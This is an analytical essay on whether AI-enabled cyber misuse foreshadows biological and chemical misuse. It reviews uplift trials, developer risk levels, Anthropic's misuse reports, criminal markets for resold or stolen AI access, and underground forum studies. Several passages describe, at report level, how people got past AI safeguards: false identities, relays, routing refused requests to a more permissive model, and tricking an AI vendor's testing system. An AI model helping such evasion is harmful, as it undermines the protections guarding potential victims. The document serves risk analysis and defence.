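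Practical skill may spread through people more than through chatbots. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, give the example of Mexican cartels, whose drone attacks rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022. They argue that conflict zones spread knowledge of how to use weapons under real conditions, and that what has spread so far is human skill. They think AI-assisted planning will probably increase both the number of terrorist attempts and their success rate, but they are less sure it will make attacks more severe, because the physical barriers remain. They don't estimate the size of these effects. If biological skill spreads in the same way, the movements of trained people would be a better warning than the number of cyber break-ins.

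Deterrence is probably also stronger against biological and chemical attacks than against cybercrime. A ransomware gang can work for years from a country that doesn't prosecute it. Somebody who released a pathogen would have most of the world's police forces looking for them, and a government that did so would risk war. So if AI made both kinds of crime easier by the same amount, we should expect many more new hackers than new people attempting biological or chemical attacks. But deterrence has little effect on someone who expects to die, and it is weaker if investigators can't identify the culprit. Anthropic notes that a deliberate release of a virus that already circulates naturally would be hard to tell from an ordinary outbreak.

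### A laboratory trial with novices

The best evidence on how much AI helps with laboratory work comes from a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked without human guidance on five tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. About half could use only the internet, while the rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

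The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

The participants with AI did better at some parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 69% of them succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. They also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Using data from all the tasks, the researchers later estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have moderately reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it.

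So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Specialists and experienced forecasters had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. At the actual completion rates, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the trial team's own commentary, says that one or two lucky participants could swing the main result.

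The trial is therefore fairly good evidence that AI did not make an enormous difference, but only weak evidence that it made none. One of its senior authors, Luca Righetti, assumed in an estimate of epidemic risk that future AI coaching would raise a science graduate's chance of making a virus from 1% to 11%. In the trial, mid-2025 models helped beginners far less than that, at least in their first eight weeks. A real attacker would have to obtain the laboratory and materials that the trial supplied, but might be more practised with AI or have better tools, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

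During the same summer, the extortionist behind GTG-2002 was using Claude Code to break into networks. The models that helped him so much gave the novices no clear advantage in completing the laboratory tasks. The comparison isn't exact, because he may have started with more relevant skill than they did. But it suggests that cyber uplift can rise a lot while biological uplift rises only a little, even if both depend on the same general capability.

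The novices may have failed because they lacked laboratory skill or because the models gave them bad advice. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model, which fits the idea that laboratory skill is easier to show than to describe. But Homeland Security News Wire reported that SecureBio and RAND reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models often gave incorrect advice. Joe Torres, another senior author, told Hindustan Times that the models' answers often "looked plausible but were wrong". A better model would not improve novices' manual skill, but it might give fewer wrong answers, and the laboratory barrier could then weaken quickly, regardless of the trend in cyber misuse.

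### Rival studies

Studies done entirely on computers find much larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), AI raised novices' accuracy on biology tests from about 5% to over 17%. The headline figure of 4.16 times more accurate appears to be an odds ratio, and the percentages imply a roughly 3.5-fold increase. The exception was a long-form virology test, where novices with and without AI scored about the same. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) advises against directly comparing uplift estimates from written tests with those from laboratories, and recommends measuring information finding, planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure separately.

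The main opposing assessment is RAND's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025). Brent and McKelvey argue that safety tests exaggerate the importance of tacit knowledge, the skill people gain by practice and struggle to put into words. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who managed complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. They also questioned three models from 2024 about recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA, and judged the models' instructions accurate. They conclude that AI could already guide a motivated person to a biological weapon.

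A 2024 review by Sara Hooker and co-authors, several of them at the AI company Cohere, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the AI of the same period. They judged the research speculative and immature, and saw no immediate risk. The two sides disagree mainly about what counts as proof. Brent and McKelvey accept accurate instructions as enough, while Hooker and her co-authors want a sound account of how AI would raise the risk and a robust test of that account.

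In the trial by Hong and colleagues, 73 of the 77 participants with AI failed to complete the core tasks, even though they had newer models than Brent and McKelvey tested. This counts against Brent and McKelvey's argument. But the participants were paid volunteers working four hours a day, not fanatics, and the bomber's patience may have mattered as much as any instructions. His case also involved chemistry, which doesn't require keeping cells alive.

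There is little newer evidence. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices wrote plans for reconstructing a dangerous virus, with help from either the company's Beam model or a rival model, Kimi K3. The trial tested whether releasing Beam would add to the danger from models already available, so it didn't measure how much either model adds to an internet search. The results were not statistically significant, and nobody tried the plans in a laboratory. Reflection says it has begun laboratory trials of more capable models. Such trials take time. Hong and colleagues finished theirs in August 2025 and published the results the following February. No comparable laboratory result for 2026 models is publicly known.

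### Which field came first?

If we go by the danger levels that developers assign to their own models, biology came before cyber.

| Date | Field | Event | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Biology | Anthropic applies its ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 | Precaution |
| July 2025 | Biology | OpenAI first treats a model as "High" | Precaution |
| Summer 2025 | Cyber | GTG-2002 extorts at least 17 organisations | Misuse |
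| September 2025 | Cyber | Anthropic detects the GTG-1002 espionage campaign | Misuse |
| February 2026 | Cyber | OpenAI first treats a model as "High" | Precaution |
| May 2026 | Biology | Anthropic finds scientists evading its controls | Rule-breaking, purpose unclear |
| September 2026 | Cyber | OpenAI first rates a model as "Critical" | Capability finding |

OpenAI's first "High" designation for biology came seven months before its first for cyber. A forecaster who relied on these designations would conclude that biological danger predicts cyber danger, which is the reverse of the claim.

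But the two "High" levels require very different capabilities. Jackson (2025), in *OpenAI Warns Its Next AI Models May Help Bad Actors Create Bioweapons*, reports that "High" in biology means a model could give "meaningful assistance to novice actors with basic relevant training", while "High" in cyber refers to automating hacking. A model can plausibly help a student with biology long before it can carry out a hack. Developers also have good reason to act earlier on biology, because nobody can recall a virus once it is spreading.

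OpenAI, Anthropic and Google took biological precautions because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background, according to Hindustan Times. There had been no publicly reported attempt to build a weapon with their models. Anthropic's ASL-3 protections include classifiers that screen conversations in real time, vetting of users who want exemptions, and measures against theft of the model. In cyber, by contrast, serious misuse was already public before OpenAI first used its "High" level. These designations therefore reflect a company's caution about a possible harm and cannot be used to measure how much misuse has occurred.

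Anthropic's later findings are more informative because they distinguish known weapons (CB-1) from new ones (CB-2). In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as very low but not negligible, given its safeguards. It rated the risk from new weapons as low but very uncertain, and judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet help well-resourced attackers produce them. According to Homeland Security News Wire, SecureBio reviewed an unredacted version of these findings and called this the first external review of its kind. In June, Anthropic said Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not crossed the CB-2 threshold.

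An earlier Mythos model had completed AISI's 32-step simulated cyberattack for the first time in April. The same family of models therefore showed a jump in hacking ability and received a more worrying biology assessment within about two months. That supports the idea of a shared capability but leaves little time for a warning. By the time hackers have shown what a new model can do, anyone with access to it already has its knowledge of biology. The only remaining delay is the time a biological attacker needs to find materials and learn to use them, and nobody knows how much AI will shorten it.

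### Anthropic's five biology cases

The observed cases fit the predicted order, but that order may mean very little because the biology cases are so different from the hacking cases. Anthropic published its first accounts of malicious hacking in 2025 and its first biology cases in September 2026. It believes no company had previously published evidence of possible biological weapons misuse on its own platform.

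All five cases involved working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that they meant harm. In the first, Claude's biological classifier blocked a grant application for research on making the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Anthropic traced the application to a platform that served dozens of life-science researchers in regions where Claude is not available. The platform's developer then built a system that sent requests to a competitor's more permissive model if Claude would refuse them. Claude later helped edit papers from the same research.

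The second researcher was planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's classifiers kept this work off its stronger models, so the researcher used Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. These models helped with data analysis, study design and ideas, which Anthropic judged to be primarily clerical help. That description seems to make the safeguards look more effective than they were, since ideas and study design are a large part of a scientist's job. But Anthropic says neither model can do expert-level biology.

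In the third case the help was more substantial. Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a whole grant application for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox, including its central hypothesis and experimental design. The classifier did not block this work because the project aimed to weaken a virus. The last two researchers redesigned venoms and toxins. The classifier mostly did not interfere, since Anthropic had built it to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause catastrophe. One of the two told Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports. According to Hindustan Times' *Bioweapons research, election meddling and a Yemen-based missile cell*, Anthropic said this was inconsistent with writing up therapeutic work in good faith.

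The scientists resembled the hackers mainly in how they got access. They used false identities, foreign servers or resellers, and the operator of the chikungunya platform regained access within days of a ban. The cyber cases involved victims, stolen data and ransom notes, while the scientists' five cases involved grant applications, and Anthropic does not report that anybody was hurt or threatened in them. These five cases don't count as misuse unless the scientists intended harm. Outsiders can't investigate further because Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries.

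The cases also don't show that biological misuse has risen. Anthropic's investigators searched 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science, but there is no earlier figure to compare this with. Such programmes can exist without AI, and may have become visible only because their scientists started using Claude. Without counts of biological misuse over several years, nobody can test whether growth in cyber misuse predicts growth in biological misuse.

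The scientists already had training, colleagues and, in at least some cases, access to suitable laboratories. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that AI adds proportionally less to what state-backed teams can do, but that even a modest improvement could matter more in their hands. If the main danger comes from such teams, useful warnings would concern their funding, their staff and what they try to conceal. The number of teenagers or criminals who have learned to hack with Claude has no obvious connection to any of these. A new way around the identity checks is still relevant, because anyone who finds one for hacking can sell it to a virologist.

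### Chemical misuse

Several of the biosecurity specialists quoted by The Irish Times used Aum Shinrikyo as their example, but the sarin it used is a chemical weapon. Developers also tend to group biological and chemical threats together. OpenAI's definition of "High" covers both, as do Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds. A company's decision to strengthen its safeguards therefore doesn't show how much its models would help with chemistry alone.

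*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares experiments on whether AI helps people with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and nearly all of them tested biology. One study from 2024 covered more than one of these fields and found no significant uplift among 30 experts, but it used Claude 3, which is far less capable than current models. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues seems to have no chemical counterpart.

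Chemical misuse could follow cyber misuse more closely than biological misuse does. Aum's chemists made a working nerve agent while its biologists failed, and the bomber Brent and McKelvey describe taught himself difficult syntheses. Chemistry still takes physical work, but it doesn't require growing a living organism. If wrong or missing instructions account for more of the difficulty in chemistry than in biology, a better AI model would remove more of that difficulty. This is a guess from two cases, both from before modern AI, and controls on materials could still stop someone with perfect instructions.

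Chemical attacks might also have their own warning signs. A poison doesn't multiply after its release, so the harm depends on how much the attackers make and how well they spread it. A group that is still learning may therefore cause smaller incidents first, as Aum did at Matsumoto. Police would learn more from investigating strange fumes or unusual purchases than from a rise in ransomware.

The public record of AI misuse contains little evidence on whether cyber misuse is an indicator for biological and chemical misuse. Anthropic's September 2026 report has separate sections on biology and conventional weapons but none on chemical weapons, and the two toxin cases are the closest it has. That might mean few people have tried to make chemical weapons with Claude, that the safeguards stopped them early, or that Anthropic chose not to publish what it found.

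## Criminal markets for AI tools and access

Few fraudsters or hackers will attempt mass killing, but their purchases may keep in business sellers who would also supply someone who does. A scammer who pays ten dollars for a stolen chatbot account gives thieves an incentive to steal more, and the seller has no reason to ask what the next buyer plans to do.

Money from petty misuse can also fund better tools, and the people involved swap advice on forums. None of this requires fraudsters to become more violent. The market's importance for mass harm depends on whether the tools and access it sells work, and whether they would be useful to someone planning a mass killing.

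### Rebranded chatbots

WormGPT, a chatbot for criminals, went on sale in 2023. Information Security Buzz reports that it cost €60 to €100 a month or €550 a year, with private set-ups costing up to €5,000. Unit 42, a security company's research team, says the developer closed it in mid-2023 and blamed bad publicity. Other sellers soon reused the name, and similar products such as FraudGPT got a lot of press coverage.

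Most of these products were existing models sold under new names. The Record's *"WormGPT" for sale on dark web in 2025* describes two later versions, sold on a criminal forum, that ran on xAI's Grok and Mistral's Mixtral. *Malla* (2024) examined malicious chatbot services across nine underground marketplaces. According to Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, that study covered 212 services, which relied on only eight underlying systems. Hughes and colleagues also found a 2024 forum post by people who said they had developed a famous criminal chatbot. They complained about the press coverage and admitted that the chatbot was little more than ChatGPT without its restrictions.

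The pattern had not changed by August 2026, when the security company ThreatDown analyzed a service called Kriminal. It found that the service ran mostly on Grok, with Claude handling long documents and Meta's Llama doing some of the remaining work. SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (2026) notes that Kriminal appears in Google's search results and has a public price list with five tiers. ThreatDown compares the cost to a Netflix subscription and considers such services dangerous because they offer advanced AI to anyone, regardless of skill.

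But anyone can subscribe to Grok or Claude directly. Kriminal's customers pay for fewer refusals and get no ability that the underlying models lack. Every company that supplies Kriminal can cut it off. *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox*, Trend Micro's test of another criminal chatbot, advised readers to "watch, not fear" such tools.

### Stolen accounts and keys

Accounts and access keys for mainstream models are more useful to criminals than criminal chatbots. An access key lets a program use a model at the key owner's expense. ReliaQuest, a security company, lists discounted premium accounts and resold subscriptions among the goods for sale. It finds that criminals now put more effort into misusing mainstream and open-weight models than into building their own.

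Microsoft sued one group of sellers in December 2024 without naming the defendants, and two months later it named four alleged developers, from Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) calls their network Storm-2139. Its members allegedly collected login details that customers had left publicly exposed, used them to enter AI accounts and bypassed the safeguards. Axios' *Microsoft identifies developers it says evaded AI guardrails* (2025) reports that they then sold access to the accounts, along with detailed instructions for making harmful images.

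In its amended complaint, Microsoft (2025) sought damages and a court order against the network. The law firm Akin Gump's summary, *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use*, says the alleged output included fake intimate images of celebrities and other sexual and misogynistic pictures. These images can badly hurt the people in them, but they fall far short of mass harm. A poisoner would get no help from instructions for making them, but might get some from a working account in a stranger's name.

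According to Anthropic, a thief can resell a stolen AI key, use it to get computing power at someone else's expense, and make their own activity look like the owner's. The activist who attacked European political parties relied entirely on stolen keys for a month. The ShinyHunters extortionists took AI keys from several victims and used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain.

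Another criminal in Anthropic's September 2026 report, a Russian speaker labeled GTG-50020, stole data from hotel-booking and financial companies before moving to a more worrying target, AI companies. The criminal tricked an AI vendor's automated testing system into giving up the vendor's keys, then attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. The stated goal was to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, but every attempt failed. This is a rare documented example of the same person using skills from ordinary data theft to try to get a more powerful tool. There is no sign that the criminal wanted to hurt anyone physically.

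Some sellers cheat their customers. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group, GTG-50021, advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly connected buyers to a different model. Its software also stole the buyers' own Anthropic login details, which the group sold to other resellers, so even a petty buyer can unknowingly become a source of stolen logins. Hughes and colleagues saw a marked increase in fake Claude offers on criminal forums in 2026, so anyone who counts advertisements will overestimate how much real access is for sale.

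### Resellers and their customers

Resellers also serve people with no criminal purpose. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) explains that AI companies refuse to serve some regions and set prices that students and individual researchers often cannot afford. Unofficial services sell these users discounted access from anywhere. Even if every fraudster stopped buying, ordinary demand would probably keep many resellers in business. This weakens the claim that petty misuse creates the supply, but the supply remains just as useful to a dangerous buyer.

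Anthropic found one account that relayed requests from more than a dozen unrelated customers. Together they exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One customer was the scientist with the smallpox-family grant application. The operator's logins led back to servers that a banned "account farm" had also used. The larger platform for life scientists, behind the chikungunya application, routed its requests through a service that does not keep customers' conversations.

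The studio behind the fake dating apps also bought access through Chinese resellers, which supplied it with a constant rotation of accounts. Other customers were far bigger. Anthropic accuses the Chinese technology company Alibaba of using nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. When Anthropic banned those accounts, Alibaba allegedly switched to a second pool. Some accounts in that pool also carried requests from two other Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

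Sometimes even the user doesn't know which company's model is answering. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek secretly passed some of its customers' requests to Claude. One customer was handling data from an agency linked to Russia's Ministry of Defence, and the requests exposed working login details for a government database.

Shared access is the firmest observed link between minor and serious misuse. Investigators have seen extortionists use keys they stole from earlier victims, and single relays serve customers who had nothing else in common. We can only guess whether the sizes of frauds and massacres follow the same statistical distribution. But a scam run on a resold account points to a gap that other buyers can also use.

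The link is limited because Anthropic does not report that any one relay served both a fraudster and someone planning to kill, and it does not accuse the scientists of wanting to harm anyone. Most of the detail also comes from Anthropic, which loses money and control when others resell its product. But Microsoft's lawsuit concerns the same kind of trade in a different company's accounts, and Hughes and colleagues independently found an active market in resold accounts. There is therefore good evidence that the trade exists, though the account of who its customers are depends largely on Anthropic.

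If a developer closes a reseller's relay that served a dating scam, all the reseller's other customers on that relay lose access too, whatever they were using it for. Investigating petty misuse is therefore more worthwhile than the harm from each scam would suggest. The benefit may be brief, though, because a banned operator can return within days, as the one behind the chikungunya platform did.

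### Ready-made attack frameworks

Attackers can get some of the most capable tools for free. PentAGI, for example, is a publicly available framework that lets AI agents carry out the stages of a computer attack. Developers make such frameworks to help security testers find weaknesses in networks they have permission to attack. According to Anthropic, both GTG-50020 and the activist who attacked European parties used public frameworks like this.

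PentAGI and similar frameworks reproduce much of the scaffolding that GTG-1002, the Chinese espionage group, built for its 2025 campaign. Anthropic claims that this method has since spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. If so, a method that a state-sponsored group used in September 2025 was available to a single activist by the following spring, which would have left very little time for anyone to act on the first case as a warning.

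The Changsha students, the Russian spies and the ShinyHunters affiliates all ran attacks through AI agents, which is good evidence that different kinds of attacker can now work this way. The claim doesn't show how many do, because a single notable case is enough to put a class of attacker on the list. It also doesn't show that anyone learned from GTG-1002, since programmers everywhere were connecting models to software tools and several groups could have arrived at the same design independently.

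Free frameworks such as PentAGI also don't need a criminal market. They would still be available even if fraudsters stopped buying stolen accounts and the sellers went out of business. Their spread therefore depends much more on legitimate security work than on the amount of petty crime.

### What researchers find on the forums

Criminals' conversations with each other give a less dramatic picture of AI misuse than the developers' reports do. Hughes and colleagues, all affiliated with the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre, searched the centre's archive of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels for terms connected with AI. They found 97,895 discussions that began between November 2022 and December 2025. Extending the search to July 2026 brought the total to 175,290.

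The researchers combined computer sorting with manual reading. For the period up to December 2025, two of them analysed about 3,200 discussions in detail, and one of the two read more than 20,000 others. They also used an AI model to pick out conversations about AI-assisted coding. About four in five of its choices were relevant, but it almost always put them in the wrong category. Those conversations were also not representative of the forums as a whole, because random samples contained much less coding and far more low-level money-making.

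Forum members speculated about criminal chatbots and asked for free access, but the researchers found no significant evidence that beginners used them successfully. Interest in them declined after early 2024. Members also found it harder to get around the safeguards on mainstream models, and from late 2024 a workaround usually lasted only a few days or a week. Many turned to open-weight models they could run themselves, which were slower and generally much worse.

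AI mostly helped people who could already program, and mostly with ordinary software. Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of a forum member using AI to discover a new software flaw, and no serious malware on sale with a built-in language model. Beginners could already buy or download working scripts, so they had little reason to struggle with a chatbot. They also valued the company of other hackers, which a chatbot couldn't replace.

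In 2026 many forum members began using Claude for coding, as legitimate programmers did. Newcomers still complained that they needed expertise to get anything useful from it. Others finished projects with AI but couldn't make money from them. AI had its clearest effects in businesses that had long depended on automation, such as spam websites, social media bots and romance scams. The researchers advised policymakers not to panic.

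Hughes and colleagues summarise an earlier study of 160 forum discussions, which likewise found very little successful use of custom-made criminal AI. Several security companies partly agree, even though they sell security products and could gain from alarming people. Rapid7 describes a volatile market full of hype and repackaged public models, but considers the demand real. Trend Micro's *An Update on the State of Criminal AI* predicted that criminal AI "won't explode in 2026, but it will get better". It also claims that the barrier to entry has collapsed, which the Cambridge researchers dispute.

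The British ransomware seller who relied on Claude to write his product is evidence for Trend Micro's claim. But he could be an exception among many more beginners who failed.

The forum study covers only forums that anyone can join, so it misses invitation-only groups, private messages and state hackers. A criminal with a profitable new method might also keep quiet about it. Hughes and colleagues reply that an effective method would normally produce guides, services and advertisements, as earlier ones did, and they found almost none for AI agents. That argument is weaker for a free framework, because nobody needs to sell it. The study's data also end on 10 July 2026, before August, when the FBI says criminals began using the ARTEX framework.

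The forum evidence and Anthropic's reports can therefore both be accurate. A few capable attackers may have gained a great deal from AI while most petty criminals gained little. If so, a count of petty misuse would miss the important change, which happened among those few attackers.

Market prices might be more informative. Hughes and colleagues quote a seller who in 2023 charged $1 for a fake nude picture and $75 for ninety. They suggest that the price of such services could measure how well safeguards work, since nobody pays for something a free chatbot will make. By the same logic, a sharp fall in the price of bypassing a biology safeguard would be a more useful warning than a rise in romance scams. But prices also depend on demand, and many offers are fake, so a handful of advertisements would not establish a trend.

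### Which goods would help a mass killer?

Zhang (2026) describes attackers by six attributes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a graduate project at Tsinghua University: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time to devote to an attack. Zhang meant the list to help developers specify which attackers they are testing a model against. It is also useful for asking what a criminal market can supply.

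Criminals can buy infrastructure and some technical help on a market, but they can't easily buy years of laboratory experience, reliable accomplices or patience. The table applies this distinction to the main goods.

| Good | Use in fraud | Use in hacking and extortion | Use in an attack with poison, disease or bombs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebranded chatbot | Writes messages | Writes simple code | Only what the underlying model can do |
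| Fake faces and identities | Deceive victims | Deceive employees | Might deceive a supplier |
| Stolen or resold access | Cheap volume | Computing power and cover | Mainly cover |
| Attack framework | Little | Automates much of the work | Little, unless the target is a computer system |

Stolen access is the most transferable to mass-harm attacks, but a mass killer would want it for the false identity rather than to save money, as a fraudster would. The dating-app studio needed millions of messages, so the price of each one mattered. Someone who wants advice on a poison might need only a few hundred answers, which an ordinary subscription would cover.

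False identities would also make warnings from chat logs less useful. If a reviewer finds a credible attack plan in the chats of a resold account, the police may trace it only to the innocent owner of a stolen key. A relay makes tracing even harder because it mixes one person's questions with those of a dozen strangers. Buying access doesn't remove the safeguards, however, as the blocked chikungunya application shows. A buyer who wants to avoid them can run a somewhat less capable open-weight model instead.

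Attack frameworks matter more for financial harm. A framework that lets a small gang enter many networks at once could help it cause a billion dollars of damage. It would not help the gang produce a biological virus or obtain a chemical, but it could contribute to deaths if attackers used it against hospitals or an electricity grid.

Money is useful for any attack, but most petty schemes earn too little to help much. Hughes and colleagues describe AI-assisted businesses that earn a few hundred dollars a week, and in 2026 some forum members supplemented their fraud income with low-paid manual work. Someone who saved $300 a week from fraud would need more than three years to collect the $50,000 that Karnofsky's hypothetical novice has. Successful extortion can raise much more, since even the smallest of GTG-2002's ransom demands would have covered that sum.

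### Earlier markets that supplied states and terrorists

Criminal sellers have supplied much more dangerous customers before. In 2017 US prosecutors charged two officers of Russia's FSB security service and two criminal hackers over the theft of data from at least 500 million Yahoo accounts. One of the hackers, Karim Baratov, a Canadian who broke into email accounts for money, admitted his part and was sentenced to five years in prison. Prosecutors said he had worked for customers he neither knew nor vetted, including the FSB. Resellers of AI access do business in much the same way, and states have the staff and money to make good use of what they buy.

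The Madrid train bombings of March 2004 are a closer comparison for mass killing. Islamist extremists killed more than 190 people with dynamite stolen from a mine in northern Spain. A former miner, José Emilio Suárez Trashorras, supplied it, and one of the plotters, a drug dealer, paid him largely in hashish. Ordinary crime thus provided both the money and the explosives. The sale of a large quantity of dynamite to a drug dealer was a far better warning than the number of drug deals in Spain, which would not have predicted the attack because almost all of those deals led to nothing worse.

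Trashorras supplied the dynamite that the bombers lacked. An AI account could have given them only instructions, so a seller of stolen accounts is a much less important supplier for this kind of attack. The closest equivalent to Trashorras in a biological or chemical plot would be someone who sells restricted materials or laboratory work without asking questions.

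## Defenders learning from small incidents

Small incidents can also make a large attack less likely. If a petty criminal exploits a weakness and somebody fixes it, a more dangerous attacker can't use it later. On this view, a year with many small incidents and prompt fixes could leave us safer than a quiet year in which the weaknesses stayed hidden.

Learning from a small incident helps defenders prevent a large attack only if the incident exposes a weakness that the large attack would need to exploit. A company that starts confirming large transfers by phone after a deepfake fraud makes the next fraud harder, but does nothing to stop someone from growing a virus.

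### From incident to repair

After an incident, somebody has to detect it, work out which weakness allowed it, fix that weakness and get the fix to everyone else with the same weakness.

Defenders can miss an attack when attackers hide their activity or victims don't report it. According to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026), a suspected Chinese espionage group exploited a flaw in VMware's vCenter software from at least early September, more than two months before the maker released a fix. The cyberpsychologist Nicola Fox Hamilton told a conference in Dublin that blaming people who fall for scams teaches them not to report the next one.

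The cause of an incident is harder to diagnose when AI is involved. A company may find out which password a thief used but not that an AI agent found the password. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) point out that AI often contributes to harm indirectly, so its role is harder to trace than that of cigarettes in lung disease.

Some products cannot be fixed. In November 2026 the security company SonicWall urged customers still using firewalls from one of its older generations to replace them immediately.

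A good repair may not reach the people who need it, and attackers can interfere with its delivery. Anthropic found that the Russian group GTG-20006 designed some of its malware to freeze security updates on the victim's computer, so that new detection signatures would never arrive. The activist who attacked European political parties tampered with one victim's backups, so restoring them would have let the activist back in. A published repair also shows attackers where the flaw was, and the automated system that Google found in November 2026 used this.

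If each of the four steps works 80% of the time, an incident leads to a repair that reaches everyone only 41% of the time. If ten incidents exposed the same weakness and each gave defenders an independent chance to fix it, the probability of at least one such repair would rise to over 99%. This is the best reason to think that many small incidents could make us safer. But repeated chances often fail for the same reason, as when a hospital has nobody to install updates and so can't act on any of the warnings.

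### The Morris worm and WannaCry

On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself between computers on the internet. It got in through flaws in two common programs and by guessing weak passwords. It infected the same machines so many times that they slowed to a halt, though it destroyed no files. The usual estimate is that it reached about 6,000 computers, or a tenth of the internet at the time, but nobody counted carefully.

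Programmers at Berkeley, MIT and elsewhere analyzed the 1988 Morris worm and circulated fixes within days. Some sites had disconnected from the network to protect themselves, so fixes sent over it reached them late. The Pentagon's research agency responded by funding the first computer emergency response team, at Carnegie Mellon University, to collect reports of attacks and pass on warnings. Many countries have since set up similar teams.

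The conditions for learning were unusually good. The worm was impossible to miss, the experts who ran the network largely knew each other, and only a few programs needed repair. The most valuable result was the response team, since it could help with later attacks of any kind. The software fixes were much narrower, and one removed a buffer overflow, a mistake that lets a program accept more data than it has reserved space for. Other programs still contained the same kind of mistake, and in 2001 the Code Red worm exploited it in one of those programs to infect about 359,000 computers in under 14 hours.

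WannaCry is a clearer failure because a patch already existed. Microsoft had released it in March 2017, two months before the attack, and the English health service's computer agency had sent hospitals alerts about it. The National Audit Office, which examines British public spending, later found that every health organisation the worm infected was running a version of Windows that was unpatched or too old for normal support. Although WannaCry had made the flaw widely known, many computers still lacked the patch six weeks later, when NotPetya used the same flaw as one of its ways to spread.

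### Adaptation before the harm

Bernardi and colleagues propose a broader kind of learning called societal adaptation, which means reducing the harm that a given AI capability does once people have it, rather than changing what models do or who can use them, as developers can. They divide adaptation into avoidance, defence and remedy. In their example, a criminal uses AI-written emails to steal secrets from an arms manufacturer. The company could make its employees' contact details harder to find (avoidance), train them to spot fake emails (defence) and keep some false documents on its servers so that a buyer can't trust what the thief took (remedy).

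Bernardi and colleagues describe a cycle in which society identifies a risk, chooses a response, carries it out and measures whether it worked. The cycle can start with a forecast, before any incident. It can also be very slow, as with smoking, which societies took decades to act on after its dangers were widely understood. They add that governments may lack the money, skills or international agreements they need, and that some damage may be permanent if a harm goes unchecked even briefly. In an epidemic, for example, defenders who wait to learn from the first case could act far too late.

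In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner called the time available for this work an *adaptation buffer*. It lasts from when we know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI until that capability becomes widely available.

Toner argues that although the best model of each year costs more to train than the last, the cost of matching any fixed level of performance falls quickly. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a high-end gaming chip in a couple of years. Governments that tried to keep a dangerous capability from everyone forever would therefore have to monitor a growing number of people, with declining success. She would rather use the time before a capability spreads to strengthen defences, and extend that time by holding back the release of the most capable models and forecasting dangerous capabilities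 earlier.

Toner thought the buffer for models that help novices make known pathogens had already begun. A laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues that summer suggests the danger was further off than she feared, since AI gave their novices no clear advantage. Defenders who act on such an early warning still gain time. Toner doesn't claim her strategy is sure to work. A new technique could suddenly make already downloaded models much better at hacking, or several threats could arrive at once.

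Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that restricting access to AI relies on a single barrier. When that barrier breaks, they say, the damage will be greater if nobody has invested in other defences. Society dealt with internet worms through better browsers and operating systems, automated testing, faster patching and payments to people who reported flaws, without restricting access to computers.

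Their best example is automated tools for finding flaws, such as fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see what makes it fail. These tools have long found flaws on a scale no person could match, and anyone can download them. Defenders gained more from them than attackers, partly because defenders had better access to the software.

But the comparison is incomplete because AI agents can now both find a crash and turn it into an attack. With a fuzzer, somebody usually has to do the second step. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that AI could upset the balance again, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk. They also admit that the US government has a poor record at the slow, cooperative work their approach requires. Their disagreement with people who want restrictions is therefore partly about whether governments are more likely to manage restrictions or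 this cooperative work, both of which are difficult.

### Project Glasswing

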